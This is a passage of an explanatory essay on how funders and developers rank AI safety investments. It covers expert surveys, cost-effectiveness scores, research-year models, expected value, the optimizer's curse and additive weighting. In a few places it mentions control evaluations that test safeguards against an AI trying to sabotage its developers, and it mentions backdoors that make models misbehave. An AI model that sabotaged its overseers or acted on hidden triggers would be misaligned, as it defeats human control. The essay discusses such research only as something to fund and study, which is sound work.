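Adding the two ratings would avoid this problem, because relabelling takes the same amount off every total. It would also lift access control into a tie for 36th place. But adding the ratings gives the same order as multiplying the underlying amounts only if each step up either scale represents the same multiple, such as ten times as much risk reduction or ten times as much progress. A funder can't infer such multiples from answers like "agree" and "strongly agree".

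Another remedy is to require a minimum score on each rating. O'Brien and colleagues say that their 15 most promising areas average at least 4 on both questions, but two of them fall short on tractability. One of the two, research on how models reason, averages 3.50. A strict minimum would have excluded that area, so it would not have had to be ranked against evaluation methods.

### Dividing importance by effort

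The ratings in a second expert exercise, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), have a more definite meaning. The exercise ranked projects to protect AI systems and to defend against attacks that use them. Most of the team works at the think tank RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. They started with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects and rated each for importance. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for substantial existing efforts.

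The final score resembles importance, tractability and neglectedness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Low effort represents tractability, and the last bracket represents neglectedness. Adding 1 counts the new project itself and prevents division by zero. A project with no rivals keeps its full score, and one with nine keeps a tenth. The formula assumes that all efforts large enough to qualify contribute equally, so a national programme counts no more than a small nonprofit. "Effort" includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money, so the score does not measure good done per dollar.

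Gekker and colleagues converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording in the scoring guide. This deals with two weaknesses of the first survey, since the scale now has a real zero and allows for projects that do harm. It also makes the average depend heavily on raters who give the top score. If one project gets a 4 from all ten of its raters, and another gets a 5 from three of its raters and a 3 from the other seven, the first has the higher average on the original scale (4.0 versus 3.6) but the lower one after conversion (10 versus 30.7).

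That result is right if the three enthusiasts have understood something the others missed, because a project with a real chance of being ten times as valuable should rank high, but it is a serious error if they merely rate generously. When 14 or fewer people rate a project, one rater moving from 4 to 5 raises its average by at least 6.4 points. That could lift research on using AI to write more secure code, which ranks fifth in importance with a score of 41.00, to first place. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

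They published one list by importance and another by cost-effectiveness. Some of the scores behind the lists show how far they diverge:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI assets | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing (hardware that shields models while they run) | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
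| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Public hub of security guidance and training material | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The public hub is about a fifth as important as confidential computing but roughly a hundred times as cost-effective. Both figures can guide a sensible decision. An organisation with a few spare staff should probably build the hub, but it only needs building once, so its high cost-effectiveness is no reason to keep spending on it. A government that wants to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights would still have to pay for something like confidential computing, even though it is far less cost-effective.

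The top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness hardly overlap. By raw score, only the auditing protocols appear in both. Gekker and colleagues count two shared projects, the auditing protocols and the risk framework for AI agents, but the framework ranks 11th on importance. It entered the published top ten after they merged two higher-ranked projects on information sharing. The published cost-effectiveness list also omits the auditing protocols, which have the second-highest score. The lists in the summary therefore share a different pair, information sharing and the framework for agents.

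The team declares commercial interests in some of these results. Three members work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming (simulated attacks on a client's systems), security assessments and audits, and two of them are co-founders with equity. Another team member co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The team discloses that both companies could gain if others adopt the recommendations. Irregular's researchers also helped design the method, although RAND had independent reviewers check whether it favoured anyone. These interests don't show that the scores are wrong, but because Irregular sells audits, a funder would do well to consult a second panel without that stake before spending heavily on auditing.

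Both exercises rated confidential computing highly for importance but lower on tractability or cost-effectiveness. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents gave it an average of 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, while the security workshop put it near the top for importance and scored its cost-effectiveness very low. The workshop's scores for tamper-proof hardware for storing weights were similarly split, at 35.54 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The panels were small and drew on overlapping professional circles, so their agreement is suggestive at best, but it makes it more plausible that protecting weights is both valuable and too expensive for an ordinary grant. The invented example may therefore be optimistic in giving its weight security project a score of 90 on misuse for $10 million.

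### Sorting into classes

Coefficient Giving set priorities without scores in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, for a $40 million call. The document marks 8 of its 21 research areas with a star, meaning that the funder is especially eager to support work there, and 3 with a dagger, meaning that proposals face a high bar. The other 10 are unmarked. The starred areas include control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if the AI inside them were trying to sabotage its developers. New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence have a dagger.

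Open Philanthropy's marks combine an area's importance with the funder's ability to recognise a good proposal, so an area marked with a dagger may still be important. Open Philanthropy says it is considering moonshots because there is a serious possibility that no current approach will be enough to align superintelligent systems. It also says that its list favours areas its evaluators know well and is not a list of the "objectively most important" directions. An outside foundation with different staff might reasonably mark the areas differently.

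Sorting research areas into classes takes far fewer judgements than ranking them. Ranking 21 areas means settling 210 pairs, at least implicitly, whereas putting each area into one of three classes takes 21 decisions. Classes also let a funder leave some hard comparisons unsettled. If the funder in the invented example stars both interpretability and evaluations, she shows that she wants good proposals in either, without claiming to know which is better. She can still choose an excellent daggered proposal over a weak starred one. The classes mainly serve to steer applicants before they submit proposals. Open Philanthropy advises applicants to avoid the daggered topics and ideally to choose a starred one.

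Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a companion guide to the research areas, uses two sets of criteria to assess proposals. A proposal must meet all the eligibility criteria for its area, and evaluators look more favourably on those that also have certain "nice-to-have" features. A control evaluation, for example, needs realistic tasks that give a malicious model an opportunity to do harm, a team that builds safeguards, and a second team that attacks them. A proposal without an attack team is ineligible, however good its tasks are. The funder also prefers, but does not require, settings in which ordinary security measures would not be enough to defeat the attack team. The guide assigns no weights to such preferences, so evaluators have to use their judgement when choosing between good proposals.

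The guide's reasons often resemble the three factors without their numbers. Open Philanthropy wants research on cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not cases where it merely gets confused, because it expects developers to fix confusion anyway as their models improve. This is a neglectedness argument. Among defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), it prefers methods that detect the trigger while the model is running. It considers several other approaches valuable but gives them lower priority because they are so difficult, which is a tractability argument. These reasons are easier to dispute than a product of two averages because a critic can point to the prediction that seems wrong.

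### How developers choose among safeguards

A developer chooses safety work for its own systems, and that work competes with its products for money. Older industries have methods for making such choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as five stages. An organisation sets its objectives and decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each harm would be, judges whether the risk is acceptable, and, if it isn't, reduces it until it is. One traditional use of this process is to rank efforts to reduce risk, so that resources go to the most valuable ones.

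For the most advanced AI systems, however, Ziosi and colleagues find that the use of these established approaches "remains comparatively limited". Most risk standards for AI date from before general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow task. The science is also unsettled, and some safety practices that developers are adopting do not fit the established process or may even undermine it. Without an agreed way to analyse risk, a developer can't rank its safeguards by how much risk each removes.

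The last stage is more a stopping rule than a ranking. A developer that follows it keeps adding safeguards until the remaining risk falls below a threshold. This helps when benefits share no unit, because misuse and loss of control can each have their own threshold, and nobody has to weigh one against the other. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar framework for AI agents, in which certain abilities, such as changing a system's settings or creating further agents, trigger audits, reviews or containment.

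Separate thresholds for each risk don't help a developer choose between projects when it can't fund them all. Suppose its misuse risk and its loss-of-control risk are both too high, and it can afford either weight security or interpretability research this year. Under the thresholds, it must do both or not release the system. If it plans to release the system after funding only one, it has no method for choosing between their unlike benefits. The thresholds also assign no value to reducing a risk that is already acceptable, even where a further reduction would be cheap.

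How a developer defines risk also affects the ranking. ISO 31000, a general international standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which was written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under ISO 31000, a developer can include revenue lost through a delayed release in the same assessment as the harm that the delay prevents. It can also deal with a risk by passing it to someone else, for example through insurance. Ziosi and colleagues follow Guide 51 and consider only measures that reduce harm. This is the better basis for ranking safety investments, because a developer's insurance against a catastrophe doesn't make anyone else safer.

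A company will often rank safety work differently from the way that would be best for the public. Gekker and colleagues call for public money for security measures that no single company can justify commercially. O'Brien and colleagues point to a similar problem with tests for hidden dangerous abilities. A developer may gain from understating what its model can do if that helps it meet a regulator's standard, so it has less reason to pay for tests that would reveal more abilities. Outside funders should therefore be more willing to fund such tests than a comparison of technical merit alone would suggest.

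Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their count of existing safety efforts misses confidential work inside companies, so an area that looks neglected may already have a team working on it. A grantmaker also cannot easily compare the cost of a grant with what a developer gives up by moving an engineer to safety work, which includes the product features the engineer would otherwise have built.

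## Can every benefit be converted into one expected value?

Expected value is the most direct way to rank unlike investments. A funder states every possible outcome of each investment in one unit, multiplies each outcome by its probability, adds the products, and funds the investments with the most expected value per dollar. The probabilities are hard to estimate, but people object more to the common unit. Defenders reply that funders use exchange rates between benefits whether or not they write them down.

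### The exchange rates inside a budget

In the invented example, a funder who picks interpretability over evaluations gains 40 points on loss of control and 30 on knowledge, but gives up 60 on misuse. If she values a point of knowledge the same as a point of loss of control, her choice makes sense only if she values a point of misuse at less than about 1.17 of those points, whether or not she has thought about that number.

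Governments also convert lives into dollars. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million for each life saved. Federal agencies value a "statistical life" at around $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. At $10 million per life, airbags provide about $50 billion in benefits a year for $6 billion.

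Writing down the exchange rates can also reveal waste. Imagine a foundation with two teams. The first could move $1 million from misuse work to control work, which would prevent four fewer serious attacks but cut the chance of catastrophe by another 2 in 100,000. The second could move $1 million the other way, which would prevent eight more attacks but raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If both teams switch, the foundation prevents four more attacks and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, at no extra cost. The old budgets missed these gains because the teams were acting on contradictory exchange rates. By not switching, the first team treated preventing an attack as worth at least a 1-in-200,000 cut in the chance of catastrophe, while the second treated it as worth at most a 1-in-800,000 cut.

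This is a strong argument for stating rates and comparing them across an organisation, but it doesn't show that every funder has one exact rate in mind. A single choice only sets a limit on the rate. The airbag rule, for example, implies that regulators value a life at $1.2 million or more, and the figure they actually use is about eight times that. A funder who picks one of several maximal projects because she has to pick something may have no view about the rate.

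In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin (2023) cite a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern as implying that a grantmaker has a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) and seeks to maximise its expected value. But the theorem assumes complete preferences, which a funder torn between interpretability and evaluations may lack.

Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the theorem. Reviewers forecast how likely each outcome of a project is with and without the grant, and how large the outcome's scientific and social impact would be. The grant's expected benefit is the project's expected impact with the grant minus its expected impact without it. When Wu and Dworkin piloted the method at the Federation of American Scientists, reviewers scored impact from 1 to 10, with each step representing a doubling, because a few projects in science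 matter far more than the rest.

Wu and Dworkin's formulas use the same symbol for a project's score on that scale and for the value that gets multiplied by the probability. A funder who follows them literally values a 50% chance of a 10 at 5, and ranks it below a certain 6. But the risky project's expected impact is eight times as large (half of 1,024, against 64). She should convert scores back into impact before multiplying, or she will penalise the risky projects whose potential the scale was meant to reflect.

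### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, commissioned some of the most detailed conversions in the field, for programmes that draw people into safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* evaluates programmes for students, and a companion analysis uses the same models to evaluate events and prizes for professionals. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them).

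Everything else needs an exchange rate. In the analysis of professionals, a professor's hour counts as ten hours from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of one. Research on backdoors counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the model then calculates

QARYs = *w* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *s*(*t*) d*t*, over 60 years,

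where *w* is the weight for the type of researcher, *a* is ability, *h* is time spent on research, *r* is relevance, *p* is productivity compared with its peak, *d* is the discount for later work, and *s* is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is this total with the programme minus the total without it.

In the simplest worked example, a programme for 100 scientists has a budget of $100,000. It raises the average safety relevance of their research from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years, which gives 0.6 QARYs each and 60 in all, or 600 per $1 million. For the real professional programmes, allowing for career stages, departures and discounting reduces the results about 14-fold. Most of the reduction comes from discounting, because at 20% a year an endless stream of research is worth only about four and a half years of research today.

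| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize contest for detecting backdoors | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
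| Atlas Fellowship for younger students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event comes out roughly 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. It cost about $15 per participant and drew many professors, who count ten times as much as scientists. The model assumes that each guest shifts only very slightly towards safety topics, but it spreads that shift over a whole career. These shifts are the weakest input. They are based on the impressions of people who had run such programmes and CAIS's judgement of which topics matter, and nobody surveyed participants before and after. Switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant can change a programme's estimated benefit more than a thousandfold.

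The discount rate matters most when the funder compares students with professionals. At the model's rate of 20% a year, a research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now, when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate. Someone who expects research to become 20% *more* valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value a year today at only 0.23 of a year then. Switching to this second view makes the student's later work about 26 times as valuable relative to work done now. The CAIS team defends 20% by arguing that early entrants shape a growing field, but acknowledges that others disagree.

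The table also describes each programme only at its actual size. A funder with $10 million can't hold 1,900 equally useful social events. The models are most helpful for redesigning a programme or comparing similar ones. For instance, the team estimates that a workshop with $75,000 less in prize money would achieve about 70% of the benefit for a third of the cost. The team says the models should support decisions rather than determine them.

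A funder could use QARYs to rank the research fellowship in the invented example against other fellowships. But QARYs assign no value to a politician's or a lobbyist's work, and they can't be applied to a guarded data centre. Ranking all four projects would require a unit closer to the harm itself, such as the probability of catastrophe. The CAIS team considered that unit, which would make programmes easier to compare, but chose research time because it needs fewer assumptions about how research turns into safety.

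### Catastrophe probability per dollar

An estimate of risk reduced per dollar usually multiplies several guesses. In the invented example, a $10 million project earns full marks on loss of control. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%, the chance that the research yields something usable is 5%, and a usable result would remove 2% of the risk, the project reduces the risk by 0.0001, or one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). With eight billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12.50 each.

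Now let full marks on misuse stand for 500 lives saved, and full marks on knowledge for 100,000 lives saved through better decisions later. If the funder treats her scores as proportional to benefit, the conversion gives:

| Investment | Lives through loss of control | Lives through misuse | Lives through knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 640,000 | 50 | 90,000 | 730,050 |
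| Evaluations | 320,000 | 350 | 60,000 | 380,350 |
| Research fellowship | 280,000 | 300 | 50,000 | 330,300 |
| Security of model weights | 240,000 | 450 | 10,000 | 250,450 |

The ranking is now complete, and the misuse column doesn't affect it unless full marks on misuse represent more than about 583,000 lives, which would put evaluations above interpretability. That is possible if the column includes a pandemic that could kill most of humanity, but not if it includes only smaller attacks.

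The conversion shows the funder what her ranking depends on, which the 0-to-100 scores did not. Full marks on loss of control represent 1,600 times as many lives saved as full marks on misuse. That gap would close if each of the three guesses behind the basis point were about twelve times too high, with true values of roughly 0.9%, 0.4% and 0.2%. Many sceptics would find those values reasonable. The ranking is therefore only as reliable as three numbers that nobody has measured, and counting future generations makes the total depend on them even more.

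### A model that prices safety in lost services

Economists often avoid pricing a catastrophe directly. Instead, they set how much of one good people may give up and ask how much risk that sacrifice can remove. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies this approach to an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the paper, a regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed, then minimises the chance that people lose control of AI.

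At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms top experts generally. Risk accumulates with time spent at each capability level and with each advance. Safety research produces knowledge *S*, which multiplies all later risk by *e*⁻ˢ, so safety work applies to more of the risk if it is done earlier. If *H* is the accumulated risk, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ.

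The regulator may take 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during those 18 months, about two months' worth. If the company takes this at a constant rate, safety's share rises to almost 15% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it uses more than a third of its computing power for safety at the start and reduces that share later, the probability falls to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the plan removes a little under half of *H*.

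Gan mainly asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also delays better models and the release of research computers to customers once the research is complete. If customers can use all of those computers immediately, each unit of lost service removes 0.084 of *H* when customers give up computing power and 0.062 when research does, so taking it from customers loses less service for the same reduction in *H*. If customers can use none of the freed computers, the figure for research is 0.111, and taking computing power from research loses less service. In the model's baseline, the better source changes when customers' eventual share of the computing power is 63.5%.

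This answer depends on how the company already divides its computing power. With the same limit on lost services, research is the better place to take computing power from if it already uses more than 63.5% of the total, whatever customers can use later. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would favour slowing research, though the figure also includes free users and internal use. The cut-off also depends on how the model values services. The 63.5% figure uses the baseline's square root. If the value of services levels off faster, the cut-off rises to 240%, so research should give up the computing power in every case. Gan calls this curvature a choice about valuation, not an estimate.

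The limit on lost services implies an exchange rate between services and the risk of catastrophe. Raising the limit from 11.5% to 34.5% would let customer-funded safety cut the probability of catastrophe from 51% to 36%. Over five years instead of 18 months, the extra loss is only about 0.7% of customers' services. A regulator who stops at 11.5% therefore values a 15-point cut in the chance of catastrophe at less than that 0.7%. The best reason to state this rate explicitly is that few people would defend it if they saw it.

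The percentages are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes safety research is productive enough that a 12-month pause would reduce it to 40%, which makes safety research quite powerful. The baseline also assumes a single company, no danger after the 18 months, and safety knowledge that never goes out of date. Allowing for continued danger hardly changes who should pay. But if safety research were only a tenth as productive, customers would be the cheaper source even when they could use none of the freed computers.

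Without regulation, a company's spending on safety depends on how much that spending adds to its profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms. Accidents such as bad legal advice from a chatbot cost the firms money but don't directly cost the provider anything. The provider may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because the fees it negotiates don't repay it for the whole benefit. The analysis excludes catastrophic risk, where underinvestment is probably worse because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not parties to any contract.

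### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Some objections to expected value concern its inputs, and others concern the rule of choosing the highest total. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave its name to a problem with the inputs. A funder who picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

If ten projects are each worth 100 and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 50, the highest estimate averages about 177. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a case from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and the standard deviation is one. The option with the highest estimate is then worth 0.85 less than its estimate, on average. This gap shrinks as the true values move further apart, because estimation errors are then less likely to determine which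 option ranks first. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures for this effect, but the gap still shrank as the true values moved apart.

The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that an inflated estimate need not lead to a bad choice. If the ten projects' true values vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the highest estimate averages about 186, while the project behind it is worth about 117 on average. The funder gets about 69 points less than the estimate, but she was still right to choose that project, because a random pick would have averaged only 100.

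Choosing the project with the highest estimate goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable projects whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half of the projects had estimates with four times as much error as the others. A funder who took the highest estimate chose one of these noisy projects 93% of the time, and usually a better-evidenced project would have saved more lives. Choosing only among the well-evidenced projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

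This seems to matter in AI safety. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points out that the value of safety research is far less certain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash. Uncertainty also varies among safety projects, since evaluators can check whether a test detects a dangerous skill much sooner than they can tell whether interpretability has made a future system controllable.

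Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. If the prior expectation is *m*, the true values have standard deviation *s*, and the estimate *x* has error *e*, the corrected value is

*m* + α(*x* − *m*), where α = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*²/*s*²).

Let *m* be 100 and *s* be 25. An estimate of 200 with an error of 100 has an α of 1/17, so it shrinks to about 106. An estimate of 150 with an error of 25 has an α of 1/2 and shrinks to 125, so the project with the lower original estimate now ranks first.

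Correcting for uncertainty can also reverse the ranking in the invented example. The uncorrected totals were 180 for interpretability and 170 for evaluations. If the funder expects projects like these to total 140, give or take 20, and thinks that interpretability's total could be off by 40 but evaluations' by only 10, the corrected totals are 148 and 164. In titotal's simulation, the correction led the funder to choose a well-evidenced project 90% of the time, and the funder chose the right kind of project in about 75% of runs, up from about 30%.

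Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this reasoning in 2011 to argue against taking very large estimates literally. If the error is as large as the claim, a larger claim can produce a lower adjusted estimate. With the same prior of 100 and standard deviation of 25, a claimed value of 200 with an error of 200 shrinks to 101.5. A claim of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 100.6, and a claim of 10,000 with an error of 10,000 shrinks to 100.06. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, also from 2011, considers Karnofsky weighing an intervention against AI risk with an astronomical estimated value.

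The correction depends heavily on the prior. Under a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, a true value of 1,000 is 36 standard deviations above the mean, and so practically impossible before anyone has looked at the project. If a few safety projects really are worth hundreds of times the average, as the doubling scale in Wu and Dworkin's pilot presupposes, the prior should have a much longer tail and large estimates should shrink less. When people disagree about whether to trust a huge estimate for AI safety, it is often because they disagree about how long this tail should be.

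Funders can't infer the right prior from the data, because they see only estimates, never the true values or the errors. Errors can also be shared. If every estimate assumes the same inflated chance of catastrophe, the projects' order may be right even though all the totals are too high, and shrinking them as if the errors were independent would overcorrect. Extra scrutiny of the leading candidates also removes some of the curse, so adding a full correction would count that part twice. For such reasons GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it does multiply the results of one much-disputed deworming experiment by 0.13. An AI safety funder could similarly multiply its least reliable estimates by a stated discount factor. The factor would be a guess, but probably a better one than the factor of one implied by leaving the estimates unchanged.

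### Tiny chances of vast value

The charge of fanaticism against the rule of maximising expected value applies even when every estimate is correct. If value has no upper limit, a funder who follows this rule will give up any certain benefit, however large, for any chance, however small, of a large enough gain. She would let 800,000 people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10¹⁸ good lives, because that chance is worth a million lives in expectation.

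A milder case shows where the problem starts. Platypus Economics describes an analysis by Chad Jones, an economist on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. After 40 years people are 45 times richer, if they are still there, and the chance that they are not is one in three. Under logarithmic utility, where every 10% rise in income adds the same amount of well-being, the gamble is worth taking. If well-being levels off as people grow rich, it is a terrible gamble. Both calculations maximise expected value, so the disagreement is about the value function. (Jones's question becomes harder if AI also cures diseases, because then there are lives on both sides.)

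A ceiling on value would prevent fanaticism, but it would lead to what Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call timidity, which means refusing a vastly larger prize at some point to avoid a minute increase in risk. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* starts from a sure benefit and offers a series of swaps. In an adapted version of the argument, each swap multiplies the chance of winning by 0.999 and the prize by ten. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 10,000 of them the chance is about one in 22,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. Someone who accepts every swap, and accepts that "better than" carries over from one swap to the next, has accepted fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show that the only alternatives are timidity and denying that "better than" carries over.

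Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is the least bad of these. One of his arguments is that if value has a ceiling, the worth of an extra benefit depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and so on how much good exists or has existed elsewhere, even though the choice can't affect it. A funder might then have to find out how well people lived in ancient India before she could choose between two AI safety grants. That is a serious problem for a theory, though many people would find it easier to accept than sacrificing 800,000 lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

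In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. This matches how people treat the most remote dangers in daily life, but it makes the ranking depend on how the funder divides her money. If she ignores anything less likely than one in a million, she still counts the benefit of a $10 million programme that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. But if she funds the same programme through 200 grants of $50,000, each contributing equally, every grant makes a difference of only one in two million, so she ignores them all. She could apply the threshold to the programme as a whole, but then she needs a rule for what to group together, since almost any remote chance looks larger as part of a big enough portfolio.

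Fanaticism is a weaker objection to ordinary AI safety work than the philosophical cases suggest. People routinely buy insurance against risks of one in 10,000, and this isn't considered fanatical. The objection has more force against a speculative project whose case rests on a minute chance of affecting trillions of future lives. A funder can check whether a project fits that description by recalculating its expected value with only the people now alive. Interpretability's lead in the table above doesn't depend on future lives, since none are counted, but it does depend on the three guesses. Where the evidence doesn't support a single number for each guess, the funder needs a rule for choosing with ranges of probability.

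### Benefits that the unit leaves out

Some people reject the totals because they omit something that matters. Often it was left out for practical reasons. QARYs, for example, leave out work by officials because the CAIS team was comparing research programmes. A longer model could show how better research and better laws each reduce risk, and a sceptic who cares only about preventing deaths should welcome that addition.

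Other omissions concern things people value for their own sake. A citizen may think the public should have a say in the risks companies impose on it, even if a vote wouldn't reduce those risks. A scientist may want to understand how artificial minds work, whether or not the knowledge prevents accidents. Others care about who bears the losses. Gan's model counts the services customers lose in a single index, so a hospital's loss of service counts the same as an advertising agency's.

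Expected value theory can include all of this in principle, because it doesn't restrict what can have value. For example, Wu and Dworkin have reviewers score advances in science separately from benefits to society, then average the two on the doubling scale. A project that scores 8 for science and 2 for society gets about 7. This method treats a full score for science as equal in importance to a full score for society, and Wu and Dworkin admit that such choices have no mathematically correct answer. The funder can include the benefit of giving the public a say in the same way, if she can decide how much risk it is worth.

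Not everyone will accept that every benefit can be converted into one expected value. Someone who thinks no reduction in risk could justify overriding the public has no finite exchange rate between the two, so giving her concern a large number misrepresents it. People who accept trade-offs may still disagree about the rates, in which case a single total reflects one person's values. Swing weights can help a group state its rates, and splitting the budget by worldview can work without agreement on them.

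For most funders, conversion is safest when comparing projects that produce the same kind of benefit, such as two fellowships. When the benefits differ in kind, funders can still calculate the exchange rate at which the ranking changes. In the invented example, it changes when full marks on misuse are worth about 583,000 lives. A committee can discuss whether the true value is higher or lower than that without agreeing on an exact figure.

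## How should weights be set, and what if they are disputed?

A funder who distrusts the conversion into lives can state her exchange rates directly, as weights. The usual way to combine weights with scores is the additive value model:

*V*(A) = *w*₁*v*₁(A) + *w*₂*v*₂(A) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(A),

where *v*ᵢ(A) is again option A's score on criterion *i* and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The conversion into lives was a case of this model. Full marks stood for 800,000 lives on loss of control, 100,000 on knowledge and 500 on misuse, which amounts to weights of about 0.888, 0.111 and 0.0006. Those weights followed from guesses about outcomes, whereas here the funder supplies them as her own judgements.

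### The condition for adding scores

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gave the model its standard theoretical basis. The model requires mutual preferential independence, which the Government Analysis Function defines as the condition that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on how well an option does on a third. If the funder would just accept a loss of 10 points on misuse for a gain of 15 on knowledge, she should just accept the same trade whether the project scores 0 or 100 on loss of control.

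Adding speed to the table would break this condition. Late results may be worthless against loss of control but still useful against criminals, so how many points of protection against one the funder would trade for protection against the other depends on how fast the project delivers.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual, suggests two simple fixes when criteria depend on each other. The funder can merge those criteria, for example by counting protection against loss of control only if it will arrive in time. Or she can reject every project that would be too slow, which often makes the criteria independent for the remaining projects. If neither works, she needs a more complicated formula, such as one that multiplies scores.

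The manual also has a quick test for each criterion, which is whether someone can score the options on it without looking at their scores on the other criteria. Most diners can choose a main dish without seeing the wine list, but they need to know the dish before they choose a wine. The test can also reveal double counting, as when a funder keeps checking the loss-of-control column while she scores knowledge. The test is weaker than the strict condition, because a funder who always prefers less misuse and less loss of control passes it even if the rate at which she trades one for the other changes with speed.

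Correlated scores are not a problem. Research that explains how models work will often help against loss of control too, but the funder can still value the two benefits separately.

*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022) discusses one further requirement. Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence is enough to ensure additivity. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds a qualification for cases where analysts define each criterion's value function independently. The funder did this when she filled in her table one column at a time. Her scores therefore have to measure strength of preference as well as order, so each column must be at least an interval scale.

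### Why a weight does not measure importance

The formal model in *Modelling preferences* adds up one function per criterion, without separate weights. The size of a function's values reflects how important its criterion is. Weights appear only when someone rescales every function to run from 0 to 100, and each weight is then the value of the full 100 points on its criterion. If what counts as 0 or 100 on a criterion changes, its weight has to change too.

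The ratio of two weights determines how many points on one criterion equal a point on another. If misuse has a weight of 0.5 and loss of control has a weight of 0.3, 3 points on misuse count as much as 5 points on loss of control.

A criterion's weight should depend on how much the money could achieve on it, not just on how important the criterion sounds. The scale in the example only goes up to the best that $10 million could achieve. If that sum could prevent many serious attacks but would barely change the chance of losing control, misuse should get more weight, even from a funder who fears loss of control more.

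The Department's manual illustrates the same point with a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts evenly enough, so the remaining difference hardly matters. The family gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and the £12 difference in price 30 points.

### Swing weighting on the example

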